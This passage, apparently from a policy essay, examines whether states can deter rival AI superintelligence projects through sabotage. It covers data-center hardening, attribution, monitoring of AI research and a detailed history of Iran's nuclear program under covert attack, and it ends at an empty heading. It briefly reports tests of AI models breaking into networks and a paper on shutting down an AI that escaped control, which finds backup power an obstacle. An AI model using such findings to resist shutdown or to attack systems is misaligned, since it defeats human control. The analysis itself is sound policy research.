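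AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards off and nobody defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. But other tests support its findings. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 63% of the easy tasks against current commercial software and hardware, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI also thinks its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber risk. OpenAI uses that rating for a model that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help.

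To sabotage a training run, an intruder who has broken into a company's network still has to understand the developer's own software, cause damage that tests don't reveal, and avoid leaving evidence. AI will probably help with these tasks too, though nobody has published a test of how well it does them. The immediate change is that many more governments have the resources to break in, whereas Stuxnet took a powerful intelligence service years of preparation.

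Defenders have the same tools, and a developer can use its newest model on its own software before anyone outside gets access. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Ordinary testing tries a program on some inputs, while formal verification proves mathematically that a certain kind of failure can't happen on any input the proof covers. Such proofs, which used to take experts years, can rule out a whole class of attacks.

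A proof about software is only as reliable as its description of the software and of what the software is supposed to do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, writing the right description becomes the hard part. A proof about software also doesn't protect against a dishonest employee or a faulty power supply, and 123 libraries are a small part of the code that a large data center runs. For the next few years, attackers may gain more from AI than defenders, because attackers can use it against existing software while defenders still have to verify that software and replace what fails. In the longer run, the advantage in software could pass to the defenders.

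RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility designed to protect a model from the most advanced state attackers. The site would divide its systems into strictly separate parts, use devices that let data travel in only one direction, and rely on formally verified components. RAND thinks governments could build such sites today with proven technology.

RAND's design is for running finished models, not training new ones. It depends on fixed software, few connections and restricted physical access, which are hard to combine with research when engineers change the code every day. It might therefore protect an AI that already guides a country's defenses while leaving its successor exposed during training. It also focuses on keeping the model secret and unaltered, which would not keep it running if someone cut the power.

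Cutting the power, Hendrycks's example of an open cyberattack, may be less effective than it sounds. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper, examines whether American officials could stop an AI that had escaped control by cutting its electricity. One obstacle it identifies is on-site backup power, which kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Backup power would also be an obstacle for a foreign saboteur.

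An attack on the grid could even do more harm to a data center's neighbors than to the data center itself. C3 News Mag's *Big Tech's data center boom poses new risk to US grid operators* describes how 60 data centers in northern Virginia all switched to their own generators at once after a disturbance in the supply. This protected their equipment but left the grid with a dangerous surplus of electricity. Following Hendrycks's advice to give data centers their own power supply, away from cities, would reduce this risk.

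Some developers are already turning to on-site power because the grid can't connect them quickly enough. *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (Axios, 2026) cites a count of 12 projects that plan to rely mainly on it. This removes the grid as a weakness but makes the site's own equipment more important. When the gas turbines at a small off-grid data center in Virginia failed for 24 hours, it had to run on diesel generators. Backup generators eventually need more fuel, so a long outage is harder to survive than a short one. A developer may also accept an interruption to a training run, since the run can resume later from a saved copy.

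### What hardening does to the escalation ladder

If these defenses work, they will block the mildest attacks first. Verified software and isolated networks make a model harder to corrupt in secret, and backup power makes attacking a power plant less useful. *Against racing to AGI* describes the unstable standoff this would create, in which a missile strike is the only threat left against the project.

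In the earlier numerical example of sabotage as a substitute for war, a government preferred sabotage to war only if sabotage cut its rival's rise by about a third. Suppose that was possible before the rival hardened its project, but sabotage can now cut the rise by only a tenth. The government is as frightened as before, but sabotage is no longer enough, so it has to accept the rise or fight.

A government might well accept its rival's rise. If the rival has nuclear weapons, bombing its data centers could look worse than coming second. Hardening those data centers against sabotage would then end deterrence without starting a war. That is bad for anyone who relies on sabotage to prevent superintelligence, but it isn't the outcome that *Against racing to AGI* warns about. The warning applies most strongly to a government that expects to lose everything if its rival succeeds, and so has little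 to protect by holding back.

Hardening also reduces tension, because a developer that can check its software and data thoroughly is less likely to mistake an ordinary failure for foreign sabotage. It also protects the developer against thieves, terrorists and smaller states, who will be able to afford far more attacks as AI makes them cheaper. MAIM would require a lab to keep its security weak enough for Chinese intelligence to get in but strong enough to stop everyone else. It is hard to see how a lab could do that when a model has broken into a hardened network for $168.

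Buildings are much harder to protect than software. Brookings lists reinforced construction, underground facilities, drone jamming and air defenses, but says they are all expensive and may not reliably protect against a sustained swarm of cheap drones or the loss of outside power. AI can help find and fix software bugs, but a data center still needs a large site and a lot of electricity. AI projects could therefore become too secure to hack while remaining vulnerable to bombing, and rivals would then be most tempted to launch a missile strike.

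## Whether deniable action can deter, and whether rivals can see what to act against

Covert sabotage is hard to use as a deterrent because it usually works only if the target doesn't know about it, and a threat can't deter a government that is unaware of it. If a government learns of a weak point in its AI project, it will try to fix it. MAIM also requires rivals to recognize which project to attack, and when.

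### Showing a weapon that works only in secret

Unlike a new tank, some weapons may stop working once the enemy learns about them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) compares them to the device in the film *Dr. Strangelove* that will end all life on Earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Because the Soviets have kept the device secret, it guarantees retaliation but does not deter an attack.

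If a state with a secret way into its rival's systems stays quiet, the method keeps working but doesn't deter the rival. If it announces that it has a method but refuses to say more, the rival may not believe it. If it demonstrates the method, the rival learns what to repair. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring told the Soviets, the Americans needed years to recover even some of the ability.

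Software flaws are even harder to use as a deterrent. The Soviets could respond to American tracking by building quieter submarines, but that takes years. A company that learns of a flaw in its code may need to change only a few lines, and can copy the fix to all its machines within days.

*Conceal or Reveal?*, a later article by Green and Long, finds that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they can duplicate it and if the rival may struggle to counter it. Their earlier essay gives an example of each choice. According to East German intelligence, the United States developed a program called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. The Soviets could probably have fixed the weakness fairly easily, so the United States kept the program secret. But in 1983 the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defense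 messages to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. The Americans had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

If a state has five independent ways into a rival's AI project, each with a 50% chance of working when needed, the chance that at least one will work is about 97%. If the state reveals one to prove it can get in, the chance falls only to about 94%. A state with only one way in would go from 50% to zero. Only an intelligence service with several methods can therefore demonstrate one without losing much of its ability to get in, and even then the developer may find the others while closing off the first.

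The weaknesses that an AI developer can't repair quickly are mostly physical, such as scarce transformers and buildings too large to hide. A rival can discuss these openly, because a warning doesn't help the developer fix them quickly. But attacking them usually means an open cyberattack or a missile. The threats that are safest to announce therefore tend to be high on the escalation ladder, while a government has most reason to keep quiet about the deniable attacks near the bottom.

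A state can sometimes show what a weapon does while hiding how it works, as Holmes (2020) recommends in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviets learn that stealth was real but fed them false information about the technology, and in 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviets had built anything to counter it. Malware makes this harder because the attacker leaves the weapon behind on the victim's computers. Outside researchers worked out from Stuxnet's code which machines it attacked and how.

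Secrecy also limits what a government's own officials know. Green and Long report that even in classified war games, many players learn only that a secret capability exists and will work. One American wargamer called this "magic pixie dust". A diplomat who knows no more than that will struggle to make a convincing threat.

### Guessing who did it

The owner of an AI project can try to deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate, but it has to know whom to punish. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem with one victim and several possible attackers. The victim may miss an attack, see one that never happened, or blame the wrong country. In 1998 American officials initially blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers that seemed to come from Abu Dhabi, and sent a strike team there. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers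 in San Francisco and Israel.

In the model, one attacker at most gets a chance to attack. The victim then sees some evidence, which may be misleading, and decides whether to retaliate. It gains from punishing the right country and loses from punishing an innocent one, so it acts only when it is confident enough. If the cost of suffering retaliation is 1, an attacker goes ahead when

gain from attacking > P(retaliation if it attacks) − P(retaliation if it holds back).

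If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the victim suspects it more and the others less, so the others face less retaliation and attack more often. Russia took advantage of this in 2018 when, according to American officials, it attacked the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. Wolitzky told MIT News that automatically blaming Russia and China for every cyberattack would let North Korea and Iran attack with impunity.

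Better detection can even weaken deterrence. In an example with invented numbers, Israel or Saudi Arabia may attack Iran, which retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who was responsible. At first, Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. Of the attacks it notices, all the Israeli ones and half the Saudi ones look Israeli. Iran then improves its detection and notices every Israeli attack, but the ones it would previously have missed look Saudi.

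| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks that Iran misses | One in three | None |
| Chance that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli | 76% | 67% |
| Chance that an attack that looks Saudi is Saudi | 100% | 50% |
| Iran's response to attacks it notices | Always retaliates | Never retaliates |
| How often Israel attacks, given the chance | 80% | 100% |
| How often Saudi Arabia attacks, given the chance | 50% | 100% |

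Iran stops punishing attacks that appear to come from Saudi Arabia because Israel now carries out many of them. Saudi Arabia therefore attacks more, which makes it harder for Iran to be sure that attacks that appear Israeli really are, so Iran stops punishing those too.

Other improvements always help in the model, including fewer false alarms and better detection of attacks that clearly identify their author. Mueller, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, calls the ability to attribute attacks "unequivocally desirable", which is slightly too strong but usually right. Fewer false alarms would matter a great deal for AI, because large clusters of chips break down every few hours even without sabotage.

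Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, are somewhat more hopeful. In their model, a state that often can't tell who attacked it can still deter some attacks by signaling how strongly it could retaliate, even though the attacker can't verify the signals.

### Open secrets

Many covert operations are not very secret. Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue in *Grey is the new black* that governments can benefit from this implausible deniability. In 1964 British officials called an operation "untraceable" if nobody could prove Britain's role, and "deniable" if ministers could still deny that role in Parliament despite the evidence.

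A covert attack can warn rivals if it is an open secret. Cormac and Aldrich describe Israel's 2007 strike on the Syrian reactor as a message to Iran that Israel was willing to act. The message depended on nobody believing Israel's denials. If the message was meant to stop Iran's enrichment program, it failed, as Iran kept adding centrifuges.

The target has to notice the warning and understand it. In the 1960s President Nasser of Egypt knew so much about Britain's covert operation in Yemen that he sent the operation's leaders a Christmas card. British raids against Indonesia in the same years were less successful as warnings because communication within the Indonesian army was poor. Warnings aimed at AI projects could fail in the same way. A company's engineers would see the damage first and might take it for a bug. Even if they suspected an intruder, the company might not tell its government,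 as when OpenAI kept quiet about its 2023 breach.

A state known for sabotage can frighten a developer without attacking again. But others may then blame it for failures it had nothing to do with, and Cormac and Aldrich warn that such rumors can raise tension in the long run. Baliga and colleagues find that attackers are also more likely to imitate a state that is already aggressive and whose attacks are easy to recognize. If China became known for sabotaging American AI, Russia could do the same and let China take the blame.

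### Deterrence by an unknown saboteur

When sabotage is an open secret, the victim at least knows whom to talk to. Hendrycks and Khoja say a state can be deterred even without knowing who would act, because it may hold back if it thinks somebody will ruin its project. If three rivals each had an independent 40% chance of sabotaging the project, the chance that at least one would succeed is 78%. Poor attribution also makes the threat more believable, since a saboteur who expects to escape blame has less reason to hesitate.

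Deniability also gives the saboteur less reason to stop. A state deciding whether to race is deterred by how much crossing the line adds to its risk of sabotage, just as an attacker is deterred by how much attacking adds to its risk of retaliation. If rivals sabotage 80% of projects that cross the line and 10% of those that don't, crossing it adds 70 percentage points. But if rivals who don't fear being caught also sabotage 60% of the projects that stay within the limit, crossing it adds only 20 points. The state may then decide that it has little to lose by racing.

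An unknown saboteur can't credibly promise to stop, either. A government that wanted to limit its AI project in return for being left alone wouldn't know who was offering the deal, and if several rivals were responsible, an agreement with one would not bind the others. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that anonymous sabotage can make racing less attractive. But the rest of their plan, in which small attacks lead to talks and then to inspections, works much better if each government knows who is attacking it.

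### What outsiders can see

A saboteur also has to know what the other side is doing. Jason Ross Arnold, writing in AI Frontiers in August 2025, doubts that the United States and China can watch each other's AI projects well enough for MAIM to work. He thinks compute, chips and data centers, which are the easiest things to watch, are unreliable guides to progress. China might buy a huge number of chips for a national cloud service, and Washington might mistake this for a race to superintelligence. Or a Chinese lab might find a much better way to train models, and American spies might miss it.

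His main example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built with much less money and computing infrastructure than leading American models needed, partly through better algorithms. Senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. This is good evidence that outsiders can misjudge a rival's methods, but weaker evidence that a country could hide a superintelligence project, because DeepSeek released the model for anyone to download.

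Arnold adds that AI development is spread over many labs, including at least a dozen working on frontier models in the United States. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for spies to report it. China can probably spy on American labs more easily than the United States can spy on Chinese ones, since American labs have weak security and Chinese labs have close ties to a government that heavily monitors its citizens. If so, deterrence might not be very mutual, because only Beijing could tell when to act.

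A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so the rival can't easily tell monitoring from theft. A state that expects sabotage also has a reason to spread false information that makes its AI look less capable than it is.

Uranium enrichment is much easier to monitor than an AI project once inspectors are inside the plant. They can count centrifuges, weigh the uranium and measure how enriched it is, and a country that enriches to 90% is plainly not making fuel for an ordinary power reactor. No comparable measurement shows what an AI project is for.

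| | Uranium enrichment | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visible from above | Buildings and tunnel entrances | Data centers and their power supply |
| Measurable on site | Centrifuges, uranium and its enrichment | Chips and, with suitable equipment, how much computing they do |
| Sign of a dangerous purpose | Enrichment far above reactor grade | Mostly in the code and in what the models do |
| Hard to see from outside | Secret plants and research on a bomb | Better algorithms, data and ways of using a finished model |
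| What inspection may reveal | Little about other weapons | Trade secrets and military uses of AI |

Better methods can create a large gap between two countries with identical chips, and satellite pictures of their data centers would not show it. At the threefold yearly improvement that MIRI's draft treaty cites, a lab whose methods were two years ahead would get nine times as much from each chip.

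Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in Kreps and colleagues why AI inspections are hard to negotiate. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look alike and it is used widely in both the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but inspectors checking what an AI could do might have to see its algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces use it.

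They do expect breakthroughs to be fairly visible, because companies lead the field and like to publicize their progress, although a military project could hide behind a commercial one. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would keep military AI distinct from civilian AI, perhaps by requiring special hardware or digital watermarks. Such choices have made long-range missiles easier to tell apart from space rockets. The two had similar launch sites in the 1960s, but by the 1970s the superpowers kept many missiles in underground silos and launched space rockets from above ground.

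A watermark on military AI wouldn't expose an intelligence recursion, because the AI systems designing their successors could belong to an ordinary company and run on the same chips as its customer service. Governments would need a way to distinguish AI research from other commercial work, which is probably harder than identifying military AI.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes monitoring compute as the most practical place to start. The United States and China could agree to declare every training run above a certain size and keep records that are hard to falsify. Special hardware might confirm how much a chip had computed without revealing the model. But each extra check could reveal something valuable, and protecting secrets would leave more doubt.

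The same problem affected the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and inspectors could also spy. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

Daley thinks monitoring is most plausible if neither side expects a lead to last. If a lead could become permanent, the leader would have little reason to give its rival early warning. MAIM starts from the opposite assumption, that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others. The more strongly governments believe this, the more they need to see each other's projects, and the less willing the leader will be to allow it.

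### An intelligence recursion as a red line

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang most want states to deter an intelligence recursion. David Abecassis of MIRI quotes Hendrycks's view that a recursion would probably last months and be visible enough for rivals to sabotage. Abecassis thinks waiting until a recursion begins is dangerously late, because governments accept AI that writes software on its own, and such an AI may be only a short step from one that designs its successor. A state could also approach a recursion so gradually that no single step seemed to justify an attack.

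Drawing the line at the abilities that make a recursion possible would create other problems. A model that gets better at programming usually gets better at AI research too. A foreign government would have to judge a model's abilities from a distance, and even developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be. They also often find ways to improve a model after training.

Rivals may also have too little time to act. Suppose spies need two months to notice a recursion, leaders need one month to decide, and saboteurs need another month to act. If the recursion takes a year, rivals still have eight months for further attacks or negotiations. If it takes three months, it ends before the saboteurs act. A covert attack that delayed it by a few weeks wouldn't make up the difference.

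Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections leave months or years to respond, and that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do. Talks could gradually clarify a vague limit on automated research, and inspections could allow earlier limits that leave more time to respond.

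Ambiguity does have advantages. Mueller points out that an opponent who knows exactly where the line is also knows how far it can safely go. But the comparison with the power grid is imperfect, because everyone would notice if the grid failed, and leaving it alone requires no change in anyone's behavior. AI companies, by contrast, automate a little more of their research every month as part of normal business, so they could cross a vague line without anyone deciding to. The comparison with law is also imperfect, because courts gradually settle what "reasonable" means, while here each government would judge its rival's conduct for itself.

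Suppose AI led 1% of a company's research and development six months ago and leads 26% today, with people still supervising the work. The company has not reached a recursion as Hendrycks and Khoja define it, because their definition requires fully autonomous research. But nobody could reasonably call such a fast rise business as usual.

It is hard to tell how soon such a company would cross the line. If the share kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100% in about a year and a half. If it followed an S-shaped curve, with the odds that AI leads a given piece of work growing as fast as they did over the past six months, it would reach about 92% in six months. Neither is a forecast, and two measurements aren't enough to tell which curve fits better.

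The last few percentage points of automation may matter most. Suppose AI did its share of the research instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed. Research could then go at most 1.35 times as fast if AI's share were 26%, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. This calculation ignores the time that experiments take, but it supports Hendrycks's view that full automation differs from AI assistance. It also supports Abecassis's complaint, because the most dangerous acceleration would come between 90% and 99%, which outsiders could hardly tell apart.

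If the company published a figure for how much of its research AI led, rivals could learn it without spying. But if a high figure could provoke sabotage, the company might withhold it or define "led" more narrowly. Threatening sabotage over automated research could therefore discourage companies from telling the public how much research AI is doing.

Governments could instead agree on a common measure and have inspectors check it. Declaring large training runs, as Daley suggests, would not be enough, since AI researchers can do much of their work with models that have already finished training. Negotiators would have to agree on how to measure the share of a project's research that AI leads, and on what share is too high. Checking that share would require access to records that companies guard closely. On the faster curve in the example, the company would be near full automation within six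 months, perhaps before the first round of talks had settled any of these terms.

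## How Iran responded to covert attack, from 2010 to 2026

Iran's nuclear program is the only one known to have faced malware, killings and tampered supplies together. The covert attacks continued, with breaks, until Israel and the United States bombed the program openly in June 2025. Iran's responses help to show whether the covert attacks substituted for war for fifteen years or only preceded it.

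Iran hit back at its attackers, sped up enrichment and let international inspectors see less, though it did not always do all three together. Retaliation makes war more likely, and faster enrichment offsets the delay that sabotage caused. When inspectors see less, nobody can be sure how long Iran would need to build a weapon.

### Attacks on banks and Saudi Aramco

From December 2011, hackers flooded the websites of American banks with junk traffic so that customers could not log in. In 2016 American prosecutors charged seven Iranians, who they said worked for companies serving Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to the indictment, the attacks targeted 46 companies, mostly in finance, on at least 176 days up to mid-2013. Responding to the attacks cost the victims tens of millions of dollars.

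In August 2012, malware called Shamoon wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, but oil production continued. American officials blamed Iran, which denied involvement.

An internal briefing note from the US National Security Agency, which The Intercept published in 2015, describes the bank attacks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear program. It adds that Iran had suffered a similar attack on its oil industry in April 2012 and was learning from what others did to it. The note is good evidence because the agency wrote it for officials, not the public. But Iran had other grievances. In March 2012, for example, the network that banks use for international payments cut off many Iranian banks.

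Iran seems to have copied the killings too. In February 2012, a month after a magnetic bomb killed Ahmadi Roshan in Tehran, another magnetic bomb wounded the wife of an Israeli diplomat in New Delhi. Israel blamed Iran, which again denied it.

There is much less evidence that these early attacks accelerated the program. Iran began enriching uranium to 20% in February 2010, before anyone had found Stuxnet. By 2007 it was already building its second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain, and it kept the plant secret until 2009.

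Inspectors kept their access to Natanz and Fordow, but Iran grew suspicious of them. In September 2012 Abbasi-Davani, who had survived a bomb two years earlier, told the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, that saboteurs had blown up power lines to Fordow. He said inspectors had asked for an unannounced visit the next day, and suggested that saboteurs might have infiltrated the agency. He offered no proof, but Iran later repeated the accusation.

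### The 2015 agreement

American and Iranian officials began meeting secretly in Oman in 2012. In July 2015 Iran signed a nuclear agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to limit its stockpile to the equivalent of about 203 kilograms of uranium. It also stopped enriching at Fordow and put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage. Inspectors could monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts and ask to visit sites that Iran had not declared. In return, the other countries lifted many of their sanctions.

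The 2015 nuclear agreement took about 12,000 centrifuges out of use, around twelve times as many as Stuxnet probably broke. Sabotage may have helped by giving the negotiators time, and it had not made Iran too angry to accept limits. But sanctions had also cut Iran's oil income sharply, and in 2013 Iranians had elected Hassan Rouhani, who promised to negotiate. No Iranian nuclear scientist is known to have been killed between January 2012 and November 2020, so the most productive diplomacy took place during a pause in the killings.

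President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them in July 2019. By May 2020 it had almost eight times as much enriched uranium as the agreement allowed. This acceleration began before the next round of sabotage, and the return of sanctions is a much more likely explanation than sabotage.

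### The explosions at Natanz

On July 2, 2020, an explosion and fire wrecked a building at Natanz where Iran assembled advanced centrifuges. A Middle Eastern intelligence official told the *New York Times* that Israel had planted a bomb. Outside estimates put the delay to Iran's production of advanced centrifuges at about one to two years. But within months Iran was installing more of them, including some it had stored under the 2015 agreement.

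Iran responded mainly by building underground. In September it announced that it would build a workshop inside the mountains near Natanz to replace the one that had burned, which had stood on the surface. This is the clearest case of sabotage moving work underground.

Five days after the killing of Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, parliament passed a law requiring the government to produce at least 120 kilograms of uranium enriched to 20% each year and to install 1,000 advanced centrifuges within three months. The government also had to end the extra inspections if the other parties to the nuclear agreement did not lift oil and banking sanctions within two months. President Rouhani opposed the law. Iran resumed 20% enrichment in January 2021 and cut inspections in February.

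The killing probably affected the bill's timing more than its content. The bill was already before parliament, where hardliners had a majority, and its deadline concerned sanctions rather than sabotage. But Rouhani's government hoped for an agreement with the incoming Biden administration, and the killing made it harder for the government to resist the hardliners.

Under the law, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit places a country has not declared. It also no longer told inspectors about new nuclear facilities as soon as it decided to build them. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to its governing board, inspectors have had no access to the workshops that make and test centrifuges since that month. Until June 2025 they could still weigh the uranium at Natanz and Fordow, but they could no longer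 be sure how many centrifuges Iran had or whether it was sending some to a secret plant.

On April 11, 2021, five days after talks on restoring the agreement opened in Vienna, an explosion destroyed the power supply to the underground centrifuge hall at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel. Two intelligence officials told the *New York Times* that repairs could take at least nine months. On April 13, Iran said it would enrich uranium to 60%, and it began within a week. Rouhani called this a response to the sabotage.

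The jump to 60% matters because most of the enrichment work comes at the start. If a plant leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste, uranium enriched to 3.67% has had about 59% of the work needed to reach 90%, the usual level for a bomb. At 20% it has had about 89%, and at 60% about 97%.

The explosion also slowed Iran down. According to the IAEA's quarterly figures, the total stock of enriched uranium grew by 525 kilograms between November 2020 and February 2021, but by only 273 kilograms in the next three months. Iran was making less enriched uranium, but some of it was much closer to the level a bomb needs. Whether the sabotage seems to have worked or backfired therefore depends on whether one looks at total output or the level of enrichment.

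Israeli officials also suspected Iran of attacking an Israeli-owned ship off the United Arab Emirates two days after the explosion at Natanz. The two countries had already been attacking each other's ships for months, so this attack may have been unrelated to the explosion.

Another attack that June damaged a workshop for centrifuge parts at Karaj, near Tehran, along with some of the IAEA's cameras. Iran removed the cameras and suggested that the attackers had used them to spy. It did not let the agency replace them until December, then moved the work to another site and eventually underground at Natanz. No public evidence shows that the attackers used the cameras, but the suspicion gave Iran a reason, or an excuse, to treat inspection as part of the attack.

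### The open strikes of 2025 and 2026

The talks in Vienna failed, and Iran went on enriching. The IAEA estimates that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% grew from about 182 kilograms in October 2024 to 440.9 kilograms by June 2025. Its total stock of enriched uranium was by then an estimated 9,875 kilograms, nearly fifty times the limit in the 2015 agreement. The agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for one bomb, so the 60% stock, if enriched further, would have been enough for about ten.

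The agency's board found on June 12, 2025, that Iran had broken its obligations to inspectors. Iran responded the same day by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing that morning. The United States joined on June 22, striking three nuclear sites.

A government that uses agents and smuggling routes to avoid a war can also use them to help start one, as Israel did in this war. The Mossad had smuggled drones and other weapons into Iran, and used them against air defenses and missile launchers as the bombing started.

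Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel. It was far more restrained towards the United States, firing 14 missiles at an American air base in Qatar after giving warning. Iranian officials said they had fired as many missiles as the Americans had dropped bombs on the nuclear sites.

The bombing did more damage to enrichment than any sabotage had. It destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three working enrichment plants, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iranian officials said the damage had stopped enrichment (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). But the uranium enriched to 60% probably survived. Much of it had been in tunnels at Isfahan, according to diplomats cited in Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*.

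Inspectors could then no longer check the uranium. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but Iran abandoned the agreement in November after the agency's board passed another resolution against the country. In early 2026 the agency saw regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels in satellite images and asked to check the uranium inside. Iran refused, saying that attackers had bombed the tunnels.

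The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, two days after a round of American–Iranian talks in Geneva. Their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. This time Iran fired missiles and drones at American allies around the Persian Gulf and blocked shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a worldwide fuel crisis. The Pentagon estimated in November that the war had cost the United States $48.3 billion.

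In June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum meant to end the war. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) describes a draft under which Iran would have to dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The head of the IAEA expected his inspectors to return, but Iran said they could only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). Fighting resumed in July. The two sides were still exchanging strikes in early December, though less intensely than at first, and ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) describes the talks as stalled.

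IAEA inspectors reached only one of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities, the undamaged Bushehr power plant, in both the spring and autumn of 2026. They have never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Nobody outside Iran can therefore say with confidence whether the program has restarted or how long Iran would need to build a bomb.

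Iran's ambassador to the IAEA called safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", while Western governments say there is no technical obstacle. Iran's president has offered inspections as part of a wider agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). That offer suggests Iran is keeping inspectors out partly to have something to trade.

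### Two readings of the same history

The dates allow a rough judgment of how closely each of Iran's actions followed from an attack.

| Attack | Retaliation | Effect on the program | Effect on inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet and early killings, 2007–12 | Probably the attacks on banks, Aramco and diplomats | Growth that had already begun | Suspicion, but little lost access |
| Natanz fire, July 2020 | None clearly linked | Centrifuge assembly moved underground | None clearly linked |
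| Fakhrizadeh's killing, November 2020 | None clearly linked | Return to 20%, under a bill already in parliament | Major cuts under the same law |
| Natanz explosion, April 2021 | Possibly an attack on a ship | Lower output, but enrichment to 60% | Little immediate change |
| Karaj attack, June 2021 | None clearly linked | Production moved, later underground | Cameras gone for months |
| Open strikes, June 2025 | Missiles at Israel and an American base | Known plants out of action | No access to bombed sites |
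| Open strikes, from February 2026 | Regional attacks and a blocked strait | Unknown | Access only to Bushehr |

Iran's retaliation for covert attacks was limited and often resembled the attack that came before it. This gives some support to the idea that covert attacks are less likely than bombing to start a war. But Iran's most harmful responses were inside its own program, so a country that seems quiet after an attack may be responding there in a way that is more harmful than retaliation.

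On one reading of this history, sabotage succeeded. Israel seriously considered bombing Iran between 2010 and 2012 but did not do so until 2025, and Iran still had no bomb by then. In the meantime, diplomats negotiated an agreement that shrank Iran's nuclear program, and that agreement failed because the United States left it.

This reading fits the years after 2018 poorly. The explosion of April 2021 interrupted talks that might have restored the limits, and Iran responded by enriching uranium to 60%. If the sabotage was meant to make room for diplomacy, it had the opposite effect. The attackers may instead have wanted to prevent a deal they considered too weak, but then the sabotage was not a substitute for war in the sense its defenders usually mean. The absence of a bomb doesn't prove much either. American intelligence agencies judged as late as March 2025 that Iran was not building one,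 so its leaders may have stopped short by choice.

On the other reading, sabotage made Iran more determined and drove its work underground. It also convinced each side that the other would never leave it alone, and ended in the war it was meant to avoid. Israel gave Iran's uranium enriched to 60% as a reason to attack in 2025, and Iran had made that uranium partly because of an earlier act of sabotage.

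The 2015 agreement doesn't fit this reading well, since Iran accepted severe limits after years of malware and killings. Neither does Fordow, which Iran had dug before it knew about Stuxnet. Iran also responded to diplomatic pressure much as it did to explosions. It began making 60% uranium at Fordow in November 2022 after the IAEA's board criticized it, and expanded production there after another critical resolution in November 2024. Nearly three-fifths of the 60% uranium it held in June 2025 was made after October 2024, more than three years after the explosion that led Iran to start enriching to that level. Sabotage may explain why Iran first enriched to 60%, but it doesn't easily explain why Iran had so much of this uranium by June 2025.

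The timing of the war had other causes. Israel and Iran had attacked each other openly in 2024, during fighting that began in Gaza, which gave Israel more reason to go to war. Israel had also badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's main ally on Israel's border, and damaged Iran's air defenses, so it had less to fear from attacking.

A combination of the two readings fits the dates best. The sabotage before 2015 may have given diplomats some time, which they used, and it did little visible harm to their work. The sabotage of 2020 and 2021 delayed Iran by months at most, came when no agreement restrained it, and helped remove the inspections that might have made a later attack seem less urgent. The attackers used similar methods in both periods, but only the earlier sabotage accompanied a serious offer to lift sanctions.

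### What a single case cannot show

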